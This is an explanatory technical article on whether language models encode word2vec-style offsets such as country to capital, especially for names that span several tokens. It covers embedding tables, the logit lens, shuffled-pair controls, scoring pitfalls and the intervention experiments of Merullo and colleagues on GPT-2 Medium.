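# Finding word2vec-style relations in language models when names span several tokens

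## Background: word vectors, tokens and the country-capital example

Word2vec, which Google researchers published in 2013, is a pair of methods for learning a vector (a list of a few hundred numbers) for each word in a vocabulary. It became famous for a regularity that nobody had designed into it. The difference between the vectors for *man* and *woman* is roughly the same as the difference between those for *king* and *queen*, and the difference between the vectors for a country and its capital is roughly the same for many countries.

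Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, also represent pieces of text as vectors, and researchers have looked for the same regularity in them. But the vocabulary of these models consists of tokens, many of which are fragments of words, so a name that spans several tokens has no single vector to look up.

### Word2vec and the claim of 2013

Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, proposed two training tasks. Under CBOW (continuous bag of words), a small network averages the vectors of the words around a gap and predicts the missing word. Under skip-gram, the network starts from one word and predicts the words near it. A follow-up by Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, gives the quantity that skip-gram training maximises. For each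 word in the text, add up the log probabilities that the network assigns to its neighbours, up to a fixed distance on either side, and then average over the whole text. The probability of a neighbour $o$ given the word $i$ is

$$p(o\mid i)=\frac{\exp(v'_o\cdot v_i)}{\sum_{x}\exp(v'_x\cdot v_i)}$$

where $x$ runs over the whole vocabulary. Every word has an input vector $v$ and an output vector $v'$, and training raises the dot product between a word's input vector and the output vectors of the words that occur near it. Words that keep similar company end up with similar vectors. The formula contains nothing about capitals or royalty.

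The king and queen example came from earlier work on recurrent networks. Mikolov and colleagues added Paris - France + Italy = Rome and built a test set of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions, with two of the semantic categories on capital cities. Their largest skip-gram model, which had 1,000 dimensions and was trained on 6 billion words of Google News, answered 66.1% of the semantic questions correctly. That figure covers currencies, American states and family words as well as capitals, and an answer counted only if the nearest word was exactly the expected one. In their table of examples, the offset from Japan to sushi gives bratwurst for Germany but, wrongly, tapas for France. They also found that averaging the offsets of ten example pairs, instead of using one, raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Later work on language models uses the same averaging.

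One line in the description of that test set matters a good deal here: it held only single-token words, so *New York* was absent. The follow-up paper dealt with longer names by changing the vocabulary. Mikolov and colleagues scored each pair of adjacent words by

$$\text{score}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\text{count}(w_iw_j)-\delta}{\text{count}(w_i)\times\text{count}(w_j)}$$

where the discount $\delta$ keeps out pairs of very rare words. They glued together the pairs above a threshold and repeated the pass two to four times so that longer phrases could form. "Toronto Maple Leafs" thereby became one token with one vector before training began. On 3,218 analogies that involved such phrases, their best model reached 72%. So word2vec never really solved the problem of long names. Its authors could choose the vocabulary to suit the names they cared about, and someone who studies a finished language model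 has to take the vocabulary as it is.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a fairly simple account of why constant offsets appear. In its idealised model, each word is a set of attributes (royal or not, male or female), and each attribute independently affects which other words occur near that word. The ratio $P(i,j)/(P(i)P(j))$, which measures how much more often words $i$ and $j$ occur together than chance would give, is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. Vectors fitted to that logarithm are also sums over attributes (plus a constant), so changing one attribute moves every word by the same step and the analogy holds exactly. The account also fits an odd earlier finding that analogies survive when researchers delete from the corpus all the word pairs that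 exemplify them.

All of this concerns vectors built from word co-occurrence. A deep network with many non-linear layers may not keep the same structure, although Mikolov and colleagues noted that vectors from recurrent networks, which are highly non-linear, got better at analogies as the training data grew.

### The parallelogram test

The standard check takes two pairs that stand in the same relation. Let $b$ and $b'$ be two countries and $a$ and $a'$ their capitals, and write $v_x$ for the vector of $x$. If the relation is a constant offset, then $v_a - v_b \approx v_{a'} - v_{b'}$, the four points form a parallelogram, and

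$$v_a - v_b + v_{b'} \approx v_{a'}$$

Athens - Greece + China should land near Beijing. "Near" means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and it does not depend on their lengths. The test succeeds if $a'$ has a higher cosine similarity with $v_a - v_b + v_{b'}$ than anything else in the vocabulary.

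There is a catch in "the whole vocabulary". In practice researchers leave $a$, $b$ and $b'$ out of the search, as Mikolov and colleagues did from the start. Without that exclusion the nearest word is usually $b'$ itself: Athens - Greece + China gives China. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out why. Write $o = v_a - v_b$ for the first offset and $o' = v_{a'} - v_{b'}$ for the second. Apart from the division by lengths, the score of the right answer is

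$$(v_{b'}+o)\cdot v_{a'} \;=\; v_{b'}\cdot v_{a'} \;+\; o\cdot o' \;+\; o\cdot v_{b'}$$

Only the middle term compares the two offsets. The first term is large whenever Beijing is close to China. Fournier and colleagues measured the terms on word2vec's published vectors, over forty relations of up to fifty pairs each, and found that the first term dominated. The similarity between offsets was always positive, but almost always smaller. A correct answer can therefore come mostly from a capital being near its own country, even if the offsets share little direction. They concluded that the usual test measures the regularities poorly, but that the regularities are real, because several standard sets of word vectors still showed them under a better measure.

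### How a language model turns text into token scores

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is tiny by current standards, but its parts are public and later models share its basic design.

Before a language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list (50,257 of them for GPT-2). The tokenizer uses byte pair encoding, an algorithm that Philip Gage described in 1994 for data compression. Models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama 3 use it, according to Sebastian Raschka's *bpe from scratch*. In a commented copy of the GPT-2 code on DagsHub, the program first splits the text into words. Within each word, it starts from single characters, joins the adjacent pair that ranks best in a list of permitted merges, and repeats until no permitted merge remains. Common words usually end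 up as one token and rarer words as several.

The space before a word is part of the token, so a word is encoded differently at the start of a text than in the middle, according to the documentation of MindFormers, a software library that includes this tokenizer. The tokenizer treats "Poland" with and without the leading space as different strings, so a researcher who compares vectors has to use one form consistently.

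Two countries show the difference that matters here:

- **Poland** is a single-token name in GPT-2. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, printed the top-scoring token at successive layers of GPT-2 Medium for a question about Poland's capital. "Poland" and "Warsaw" both appear in that list, each as one token.
- **New Zealand** is a multi-token name. Merges happen only inside one word at a time, so no token can span the gap between "New" and "Zealand", and the name needs at least two tokens however often it occurs in the training text.

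A name can also split into several tokens without containing a space. Merullo and colleagues give the example of capitalised "Purple", which becomes "Pur" and "ple", while lower-case "purple" is one token. "Pur" begins many other words, so its vector represents the colour poorly.

The largest GPT-2 first converts each token into a vector, as nostalgebraist describes in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. Its embedding table has 50,257 rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and each row is a vector of 1,600 numbers. The model looks up the row for each token of the text and adds a vector that encodes the token's position. The resulting vectors, one per position, then pass through 48 layers.

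Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

$$h \leftarrow h + \text{attention update},\qquad h \leftarrow h + \text{feed-forward update}$$

The hidden state $h$ is the running vector at a given position after a given layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by the unembedding, a matrix with one row $u_t$ per token. Each token $t$ gets the score $u_t\cdot h$, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total.

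GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. Hugging Face, whose software library many researchers use to run the model, lists this sharing as the default setting. With a shared matrix, the model uses the same vector to represent "Warsaw" as an input and to score it as an answer. As a result, adding the difference Warsaw - Poland to a final hidden state always raises the score of "Warsaw" relative to "Poland", by exactly the squared length of that difference. This isn't guaranteed in models that learn the two matrices separately.

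### The logit lens

Because every layer only adds to the same running vector, we can apply the unembedding before the last layer. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in the same post, takes the hidden state after layer 12, for example, normalises it as the model would at the end, and multiplies it by the unembedding. This gives each token a logit, its score before the softmax, and shows which tokens score highest at that layer. In GPT-2, the early layers often gave nonsense, later ones gave plausible guesses of the right kind of word, and the guesses then settled on the model's final output, often well before the last layer.

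nostalgebraist acknowledged that the hidden state may hold plenty of information that the logit lens doesn't show as token scores. In one example, GPT-2 had to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in a passage. The word appeared in the lens only in the last few layers, although the model must have carried it in some form all along. A network could also rotate its vectors between layers and still compute exactly the same answers, but the lens would then produce gibberish. A milder problem seems to occur in practice. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two other openly available models. So if "Warsaw" appears in the lens, the hidden state points towards that token, but one can conclude very little from its absence.

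The lens has a more basic limit with names that span several tokens. It gives one score per vocabulary token, so a single-token name like "Poland" can rank first, but a researcher sees at best the first token of a name like "New Zealand".

### Where a relation might be found

"Does the model have a country-to-capital vector?" could mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

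The embedding table is the closest match to word2vec because each token has one row, regardless of context. A word2vec-style relation would mean that Warsaw - Poland is roughly equal to Beijing - China among those rows, which anyone can check without running the model. But a regular offset in the table might be a by-product of word statistics that no later layer uses. Also, a name like New Zealand spans at least two tokens, and there is no agreed way to combine their rows.

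A second candidate is the hidden states, the vectors after a given layer. Any claim about them has to specify the layer, the position and the surrounding text, since all three change the vector. A multi-token name has one hidden state per token at each layer. In GPT-2, each state depends only on the current and earlier tokens, so the state at "Zealand" can reflect both words of "New Zealand", but the state at "New" cannot.

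The relation could also be in the updates, the vectors that layers add to the model's hidden state. If so, some layer would add roughly the same vector whenever the text calls for a capital, and this vector would turn a state that decodes to "Poland" into one that decodes to "Warsaw", and likewise "China" into "Beijing". Because this is a claim about what the model does, testing it requires intervening on the model as it runs, as Merullo and colleagues did with GPT-2 Medium.

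In *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* (2023), Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs), described the embedding table as a massive lookup table with a surprising amount of linear structure, including some real word2vec-style relations between pairs of tokens. He wrote that this is "hard to properly search for, because most interesting entities are multiple tokens." He treated common countries and their capitals as an exception, an idea he took from Merullo and colleagues. For those pairs, he found an average offset that carried over to unseen countries far better than a random vector did, though it fell well short of the word2vec ideal.

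Testing only single-token names biases the sample toward the countries that the training text mentions most, since a tokenizer keeps a name whole mostly because the name is frequent. A regularity among France, Poland and China is therefore weak evidence about Burkina Faso.

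## Testing a relation on single-token pairs

Single-token pairs are still the natural place to start, because nobody has to decide how to combine the rows of several fragments.

### The procedure

For countries and capitals, the test goes like this:

1. List the pairs from a source outside the model, such as an almanac or a published test set.
2. Write every name in the same form, normally with its leading space and its usual capital letter. Keep a pair only if the tokenizer returns one token for the country and one for the capital (which drops New Zealand, among others).
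3. Choose the embedding table or the unembedding, which can give different results in models that don't share one matrix between them.
4. Set some pairs aside at random. On the remaining $N$ pairs, with countries $b_i$ and capitals $a_i$, average the offsets:

$$m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_{a_i}-v_{b_i}\right)$$

5. For each held-out pair, compute the cosine between its own offset and $m$.
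6. Add $m$ to each held-out country's vector, rank the vocabulary by cosine similarity with the result, and record whether the right capital comes first.

The uniform spelling in step 2 matters because leading spaces can affect the offsets. In *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, Nanda lists "begins with a space" among the features that token tables represent strongly. If the countries in a sample had a leading space and the capitals did not, every offset would include the same change from "space" to "no space", and the offsets would look parallel for a reason unrelated to capitals.

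The held-out pairs in step 4 are there because an average always resembles the things that went into it. Fournier and colleagues give the exact amount. If $S$ is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs, then the average cosine between $N$ offsets and their own mean direction (after scaling each offset to length 1) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}+\frac{N-1}{N}\,S}$$

Even if the offsets have nothing in common and $S=0$, the score is 0.14 with fifty pairs and 0.32 with ten. Scoring held-out pairs avoids this inflation. The single-token filter leaves few pairs, which makes the result from one random split noisy, so it is better to repeat the split many times or leave out one pair at a time.

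Averaging the offsets of several pairs helps because it cancels much of what distinguishes Athens from Greece apart from the relation. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, found that simple averaging over several pairs beat the best earlier methods for solving analogies.

### Nanda's measurement

Nanda ran this kind of test on a language model's token table in 2023. He averaged the offsets between single-token countries and their capitals, and the average explained 18.58% of the variance for unseen countries, compared with 0.25% for a randomly chosen vector.

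The post doesn't give the model, the formula or the number of pairs. It mentions a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which fits GPT-2 but isn't enough to identify the model. Nanda's remark that cosine similarity tracks only direction suggests that the percentage is a squared cosine, meaning the share of an offset's squared length that lies along the average direction. In that case the cosine is $\sqrt{0.1858}\approx 0.43$, an angle of about 64 degrees. The random baseline of 0.25% is also about the right size for a single random draw under this reading, since a random direction in $d$ dimensions has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any fixed vector, which is 0.25% for 400 dimensions and 0.1% for 1,000.

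Nanda cautioned that he expected a true word2vec relation to come closer to 100%. He also noted that a cosine ignores length, whereas a relation that works by addition needs offsets of constant length and direction. His intuition, though, was that models work with directions and that the exact length matters little for a yes-or-no property.

A ratio of 74 to 1 over a random vector is strong evidence that the offsets share a direction, but that direction may have little to do with which capital belongs to which country.

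### Why a random vector is too weak a control

We can rewrite the average offset as

$$m=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}v_{a_i}-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}v_{b_i}$$

This is the mean capital minus the mean country. If we match France with Ottawa and Canada with Paris, $m$ stays the same. (If we scale each offset to length 1 before averaging, it stays only roughly the same.) So $m$ may just be the gap between two classes of word. Country names occur in similar contexts and tend to lie in one region of the space, and city names tend to lie in another. Any step from the first region to the second points in roughly the same direction, including the step from France to Ottawa. A random vector is unlikely to point that way, so $m$ would beat it even if the embedding table contained no information about which capital belongs to which country.

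An artificial example, constructed here and not taken from any paper, puts numbers on this. Let

$$\text{country}_i=u+s_i,\qquad \text{capital}_i=v+t_i$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the centres of the two classes, $s_i$ is whatever is specific to country $i$, and $t_i$ is whatever is specific to its capital. Suppose that the gap $v-u$ has length 1, that every $s_i$ and $t_i$ has length 1, and that these specific parts are at right angles to one another and to $u$ and $v$. With many pairs, the average offset is then very nearly $v-u$, and the offset of pair $i$ is $(v-u)+(t_i-s_i)$.

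The first case is a table that encodes the relation perfectly, so that $t_i=s_i$. Every true offset is then $v-u$, and its squared cosine with the average offset is 1. If we match country $i$ with the capital of country $j$, the offset becomes $(v-u)+s_j-s_i$. Its squared length is $1+1+1=3$, of which only 1 lies along the average offset, so the squared cosine is 1/3.

In a table where $t_i$ has nothing to do with $s_i$, the true offset $(v-u)+t_i-s_i$ also has squared length 3, and its squared cosine is 1/3, the same as for the shuffled pairs.

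| | True pairs | Shuffled pairs | Right capital, among capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t_i=s_i$ | 1 | 1/3 | always |
| $t_i$ unrelated to $s_i$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | at chance |

The last column follows because adding the average offset to country $i$ gives $v+s_i$. This point is the right capital in the perfect table, but in the other table it is equally close to every capital.

So a table with no country-to-capital pairing can explain 33% of the variance, more than Nanda's 18.58%. To get 18.58% without any pairing, the gap between the classes would need to be only about 0.68 times as long as the specific parts. The relation may well be present in Nanda's table, but comparing it with a random vector can't show whether it is.

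The control for this is to repeat steps 5 and 6 with each held-out country matched to a wrong capital. Shuffling only the pairs that go into the average would not change $m$, because the average offset is just the average capital vector minus the average country vector. For the same reason, shuffling the held-out pairs doesn't change the average projection of their offsets onto $m$. True pairs get a higher cosine mainly because their offsets are shorter. For example, Warsaw's vector is closer to Poland's than to France's.

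The cosine can also be a rather insensitive measure of pairing. Suppose each capital shares a little with its country, so that $s_i\cdot t_i=0.2$. The squared cosine is then $1/2.6$, or 0.38, for true pairs and 0.33 for shuffled ones, a difference one could easily miss in a small, noisy sample. Yet the right capital is always the nearest one in this idealised example.

### What shuffled pairs show in real vectors

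Fournier and colleagues proposed a control of this sort in 2020. For each relation, they shuffled the second words fifty times, each time leaving no true pair intact. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that two randomly drawn true offsets have a higher cosine than two offsets from shuffled pairs. The score ranges from 0.5 at chance to 1 for perfect separation.

They used the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has ten "encyclopedic" relations, including capitals and the sounds and shelters of animals. For word2vec's published vectors, the average cosine between true offsets in this group was 0.198. After shuffling, it was still 0.170, so about six-sevenths of the apparent regularity came from the classes rather than the pairing. The pairing score was 0.559, only slightly above chance.

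The same paper includes the token tables of two language models, GPT-2 and BERT (a 2018 model from Google). GloVe, in the second row, fits word vectors to co-occurrence counts. Derivational relations link words like *able* and *unable*.

| Vectors | Encyclopedic: cosine between offsets | Encyclopedic: pairing score | Derivational: pairing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.198 | 0.559 | 0.679 |
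| GloVe | 0.255 | 0.623 | 0.710 |
| BERT token table | 0.151 | 0.569 | 0.632 |
| GPT-2 token table | 0.071 | 0.513 | 0.732 |

GPT-2's table scores 0.513 on encyclopedic relations, barely distinguishable from chance, and the ordinary analogy test succeeded on only 1.4% of those questions. The table did better than the other three on derivational relations, so it does have linear structure, but that structure concerns word formation far more than facts about the world. These scores are averages over ten relations, and capitals are usually among the easiest, so 0.513 is not a score for capitals. Still, such a low average makes it risky to assume that Nanda's 18.58% reflects pairing.

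These figures also suggest that Nanda judged his own result too harshly. With many pairs, the square of the average cosine with the mean direction roughly equals the average cosine between offsets. On that scale, word2vec's own encyclopedic relations explain about 20% of the variance. Capitals alone probably do better, but even word2vec doesn't reach the 100% that Nanda had in mind.

### Results from the output table

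If every capital's row in the unembedding differed from its country's row by the same vector, then moving the final hidden state along that vector would raise every capital's probability relative to its country's.

Measuring angles between these rows is less straightforward than it looks. One could multiply every final hidden state by an invertible matrix and compensate in the unembedding, and all the scores would stay the same while the angles between rows changed. Equal offsets would remain equal, but a cosine of 0.4 could become 0.2 or 0.6. Park, Choe and Veitch therefore replaced the ordinary dot product with what they call a causal inner product. In their concrete version,

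$$\langle x,y\rangle_C=x^{\top}\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,y$$

where $\gamma$ is the unembedding row of a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, and $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ records how much the rows vary in each direction. The effect is to shrink the directions in which all rows vary a lot. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), they found linear representations for country to capital, for male to female and for English to French, and the directions were at right angles for concepts that can vary independently of each other.

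Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) used the same 27 concepts, which Park and colleagues had built on BATS, to examine the unembedding of Meta's open model LLaMA-2-7B in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. Offsets from the same concept were noticeably aligned, and offsets from different concepts were almost at right angles.

Other concepts make a better control than a random vector because they are differences between real words, but they don't test the pairing either. A table could contain a gap between countries and cities, and an unrelated gap between male and female words, without linking any particular country to its capital. Using the output table doesn't solve the problem of long names either. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that this method is limited to concepts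 that pairs of single tokens can express.

### Faults in the scoring

The difficulty of retrieval, step 6 of the procedure, depends on the list of candidates. It looks like the more demanding test because the right capital has to beat every other token.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much the test depends on excluding the input words from the candidate answers. He trained word2vec vectors on web pages and Wikipedia. When no words were excluded, the word nearest to the result was the third input (China, in Athens - Greece + China) in 93% of cases and the first (Athens) in 5%. Linzen granted that a sensible person would also rule out the words in the question, but objected that a rule built into the solver can't count as evidence about the geometry.

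Fournier and colleagues worked out when the right answer would win without the exclusion. Write $o$ for the offset from Greece to Athens and $o'$ for the offset from China to Beijing. For vectors of length 1, Beijing outranks China only if

$$o\cdot o' > 1-\cos(v_{\text{China}},v_{\text{Beijing}})$$

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of $o'$. If the two offsets are about equally long, as they were in practice, the cosine between them has to exceed 0.5. The average cosine for word2vec's encyclopedic relations was 0.198, so the failure is unsurprising.

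A test on a language model's vocabulary needs to exclude more than one token per input word, because "Poland" with and without its leading space are both likely to lie near the starting point. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, found a similar problem with ordinary words. When they used word vectors to find the colour of a potato, the result tended to be "potatoes". They recommended excluding other forms of the input words too.

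#### Checking what the offset contributes

When the input words are excluded from the candidate answers, the nearest remaining word may be the right answer whatever the offset is. Linzen checked this by ignoring the offset and returning the nearest neighbour of the third word. For plurals, this answered 70% of the questions correctly. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it still answered 45%. Averaged over all fourteen categories of the 2013 test set, adding the offset scored 60% and the nearest neighbour about 24%, so the offset did help in most categories.

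Accuracy alone doesn't show how much the offset method improves on a nearest-neighbour baseline. Linzen compared vectors trained with a context of two words on each side with vectors trained with ten. The offset method scored 53% with the two-word vectors and 58% with the ten-word vectors. But it beat the baseline by 42 points with the two-word vectors and by only 33 with the ten-word vectors, so the vectors with the lower accuracy gave more evidence of consistent offsets.

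He also reversed the questions. The offset from $x$ to $y$ is the negative of the offset from $y$ to $x$, so a test that measured only offsets should give similar results in both directions. On well-known capitals, accuracy fell from 90% when going from capital to country to 53% when going from country to capital, the direction that concerns us here. Across categories, the changes in accuracy correlated with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline (0.72), which suggests that much of the asymmetry comes from how crowded the answer's neighbourhood is.

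#### Short candidate lists

A random guess is right 5% of the time when the only candidates are twenty capitals, but 0.002% of the time when there are 50,000 candidate tokens. Restricting the candidates to capitals also removes most of the likely wrong answers, such as the name of the country itself, the names of its neighbours and the word for its people.

Success on a list that contains only capitals doesn't show that the offset did anything. In the artificial example above, adding the average offset raises the dot product with every capital by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking. Picking Warsaw from such a list therefore tests whether Warsaw resembles Poland in particular, which is a necessary part of the relation and the part that a shuffled-pair control checks. The offset helps only when the candidates include other kinds of words. Reporting retrieval on both a capitals-only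 list and a mixed list, with and without the offset, separates the offset's contribution from that of the resemblance between each country and its capital.

Drozd and colleagues combined cosine similarity with an estimate of how likely a candidate was to belong to the right class of words, which improved accuracy by up to 30% for some relations. This is a sensible way to answer analogy questions, but a researcher who wants to know what the offset itself encodes has to keep the two measures separate.

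#### Relations that are not one-to-one

When Linzen reversed the questions, accuracy fell most for American cities and states, from 69% when the question asked for the state to 17% when it asked for the city. Adding an offset to a vector gives only one result, and while Chicago is in one state, Illinois has many cities. Two cities in the same state also can't have equal offsets to that state unless they have the same vector.

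Gladkova and colleagues built BATS partly to handle questions with several good answers. It has 40 relations with 50 pairs each, and it accepts any of the good answers to a question (both "mammal" and "canine" for a dog). This corrects the scoring but doesn't make the vector offsets any more consistent from pair to pair.

Capitals were unusual in their results. With vectors of 1,000 dimensions built from co-occurrence counts, accuracy on capitals was between 69% and 79%, depending on the size of the context window. Accuracy never exceeded 29% on countries' languages, 18% on the counties of British cities, or 3% on the sounds animals make. GloVe vectors that scored 80.4% on the 2013 test set scored only 28.5% on BATS, partly because capitals account for about 57% of the semantic questions in the older set. Countries and capitals are close to a best case because they are nearly one-to-one,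 frequent in text and, in word vectors at least, exceptionally regular, so a good score on them is weak evidence about other relations.

### When co-occurrence should give a constant offset

Korchinski and colleagues' theory helps to explain when a relation should work. It assumes that each attribute of a word independently affects which other words appear near it. The model is exact only for an idealised vocabulary with a word for every combination of attributes. But in simulations with noise that kept only 15% of the possible words, and so removed more than 97% of the co-occurrence table, analogies still worked very well as long as the vectors had at least as many dimensions as there were attributes.

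For capitals, the condition is that Warsaw shares every attribute of Poland except those that separate capitals from countries. In the notation of the artificial example, this means $t_i=s_i$. Warsaw and Poland plausibly share the attribute "Polish", but a city also has a climate, a football club and perhaps a stock exchange. Some names also have other uses, such as "Washington", which is also the name of a state and a president. Korchinski and colleagues list words with several meanings among the limitations of their model.

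The theory gives a reason to expect some constant offsets in a language model's token table but doesn't predict how strong they will be. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) used GloVe vectors to measure the answers that people and six language models gave to word analogies, so the result isn't evidence about the models' own token tables.

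### Searching for relations that nobody has listed

All of these tests start with a list of pairs that somebody supplied. Could a program find the relations on its own by looking for offsets that recur throughout the table?

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 2.5 billion ordered pairs. Each offset in the largest GPT-2 has 1,600 numbers, so storing every offset at four bytes per number would take about 16 terabytes. Comparing every offset with every other would take about $3\times10^{18}$ cosines. Approximate methods could considerably reduce the storage and computation, so the size of the search alone doesn't make it impossible.

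False positives are probably the worse problem. Fifty countries and fifty capitals produce 2,500 offsets that point in roughly the same direction, but only fifty of them join a country to its own capital. Any two compact classes of words produce roughly parallel offsets in the same way. When Fournier and colleagues drew the first words from one encyclopedic relation and the second words from another, the average cosine between offsets was 0.260, higher than the 0.198 for the real relations. A search for parallel offsets would find many such pairs of classes, and a shuffled-pair control can't filter them out until someone proposes how the members of the two classes pair up.

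Spelling can supply that proposal for some relations. Gladkova and colleagues cite Soricut and Och (2015), who used analogies to derive morphological categories from unannotated text. A program can easily pair "walk" and "walking" as candidates because they share a stem, but the spelling of "Poland" gives no clue to "Warsaw". For factual relations, researchers therefore rely on existing lists, as Jiang and colleagues did with concepts built on BATS. Such a search can only confirm relations someone has already thought of.

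A model may not use a relation even if the relation passes all of these tests. Nanda's post also describes a direction in the token table that tracks the number of characters in a token. A reader tested whether Pythia-70m, a small open model, used this direction to place line breaks in text with lines of equal width, and found that removing it had little or no effect. Someone replied that intervening on the same kind of direction in another model had a large effect.

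## Checking that the model uses the relation: the experiments of Merullo and colleagues

Merullo and colleagues (2023, published at the NAACL conference in 2024) intervened on language models as they ran to test whether the models use the step from country to capital. Their detailed results are for GPT-2 Medium, which was already small and old when they studied it, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The method can be applied to any model whose internals are open.

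### Following one prompt through the layers

The prompt contains a question about the capital of France, the answer Paris, and a question about the capital of Poland, and ends where the second answer should begin. Merullo and colleagues applied the logit lens at the prompt's last position after each of the 24 layers, which they number from 0 to 23. The top tokens were nonsense up to layer 11. The top token was "St" at layer 14, "Poland" from layer 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" from layer 19 to the end.

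They divided this sequence into argument formation (the country rises to the top), function application (the capital abruptly replaces it) and saturation (the top token stops changing). When they plotted the ranks of country and capital over many correctly answered questions, the two curves crossed in an X. Most of the other models they tested showed the same X at a similar relative depth, about two-thirds of the way through the layers. These ranged from the smallest GPT-2 to GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion.

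The X comes only from logit lens readings, which show what is present at a layer and not what the model uses, as *PatchLens* (2026) cautions. "Poland" could therefore be a by-product that no later layer needs. How the last stage looks also depends on whether the plot shows ranks or probabilities. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, repeated the trace on the smallest GPT-2 using probabilities, and both the country's and the capital's probability dropped steeply in the last two layers. A plot of ranks can hide such a drop, because a token can stay in first place while its probability falls.

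Merullo and colleagues then looked inside layer 19, where attention acts first and the feed-forward network second. After the attention update, the top token was still "Poland". Write $x$ for the hidden state at that point and $o$ for the output of the feed-forward network:

$$o=\text{FFN}_{19}(x),\qquad h_{19}=x+o$$

Here $x$ decodes to "Poland" and $x+o$ decodes to "Warsaw". Since the network computes $o$ from $x$, $o$ could contain "Warsaw" itself, in which case adding it to a state for China would also give "Warsaw". But $o$ could instead be a general step from a country to its capital, and then the same addition would give "Beijing".

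### Moving the update into unrelated text

The experiment to separate these had four steps:

1. Run a capital question once and record $o$.
2. Build a sequence from three random words and a country, such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model tends to continue the pattern, so "China" comes to the top at the last position, but nothing in the text hints at capitals.
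3. Run the model on this sequence, and in layers 18 to 23 replace whatever the feed-forward networks produce with the recorded $o$.
4. See how far the country's capital has risen in the ranking of tokens.

They did the same with a vector for capitalising a word ("brown" to "Brown") and one for putting a verb into the past tense. Each vector came from a single prompt.

In their example, Beijing rose to first place. Across the countries, the capital moved from about rank 10 to about rank 3. The vector worked nearly as well for American states, which were not used to find it, and their capitals moved from about rank 17 to rank 4.

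| Relation | Right answer ranks first | No real effect | No real effect on other kinds of word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | 37% | 20% (American states) |
| Lower case to capitalised | 53.5% | 4% | 5% (words other than colours) |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | 19% | 22% (irregular verbs) |

The ranks come from averaging $1/\text{rank}$, which gives heavy weight to first places. A rank of 3 corresponds to an average of 0.33, and the 21.3% of capitals in first place contribute 0.21 of that. The others must average about 0.15, which corresponds to sixth or seventh place. So the vector clearly moves the correct capital up the ranking, but usually not to first place.

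When the intervention failed on a country, the model's top prediction usually remained the country's own name. Sometimes it was an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspected that the model had only weak associations for rarely mentioned countries. They also found that the intervention worked less well on words that the tokenizer splits, which the next section discusses.

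Replacing the output of a single layer wasn't enough to rank the answer first. Replacing any one layer from 18 onwards raised its rank by roughly the same amount. Merullo and colleagues inferred that several layers make similar small updates, so layer 19 is probably where the gradual change becomes large enough for a different answer to rank first. Because one replacement wasn't enough, the test sequence received six copies of a vector that the original prompt had produced once.

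The vector also helped when the prompt contained no worked example. GPT-2 Medium then gave the capital as its next token for only 5.6% of countries, and replacing the feed-forward outputs in layers 19 to 23 with $o$ raised this to 33.0%. Much of the gain may be due to format. Without this replacement, the model answered the Poland question with a full sentence that ended in "Warsaw", so it could produce the capital but didn't begin with it. In the lens, "Poland" was the top token from layer 18 to layer 22, and then "The" displaced it.

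### What the vector supplies and what the hidden state must already hold

If we ignore the final normalisation and the attention updates after the first replacement, the score of token $t$ after adding $o$ is

$$u_t\cdot(x+o)=u_t\cdot x+u_t\cdot o$$

The second term is the same for every country, so it can raise the scores of capitals and lower those of countries, but it can't select Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland. That choice has to come from the first term, so the state that decodes to "China" must already score Beijing above most other capitals. The average offset in the token table has the same limit. Answering Vienna for Armenia is a mistake one would expect when a country's state only weakly favours its own capital.

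The vector $o$ might represent "capital of", or it might just represent "name a city". A good control would be a vector taken from prompts that ask for some other city in a country. The American states provide some evidence for "capital of", because many state capitals are far from being the state's best-known city, and a general push towards famous cities shouldn't bring them up to rank 4.

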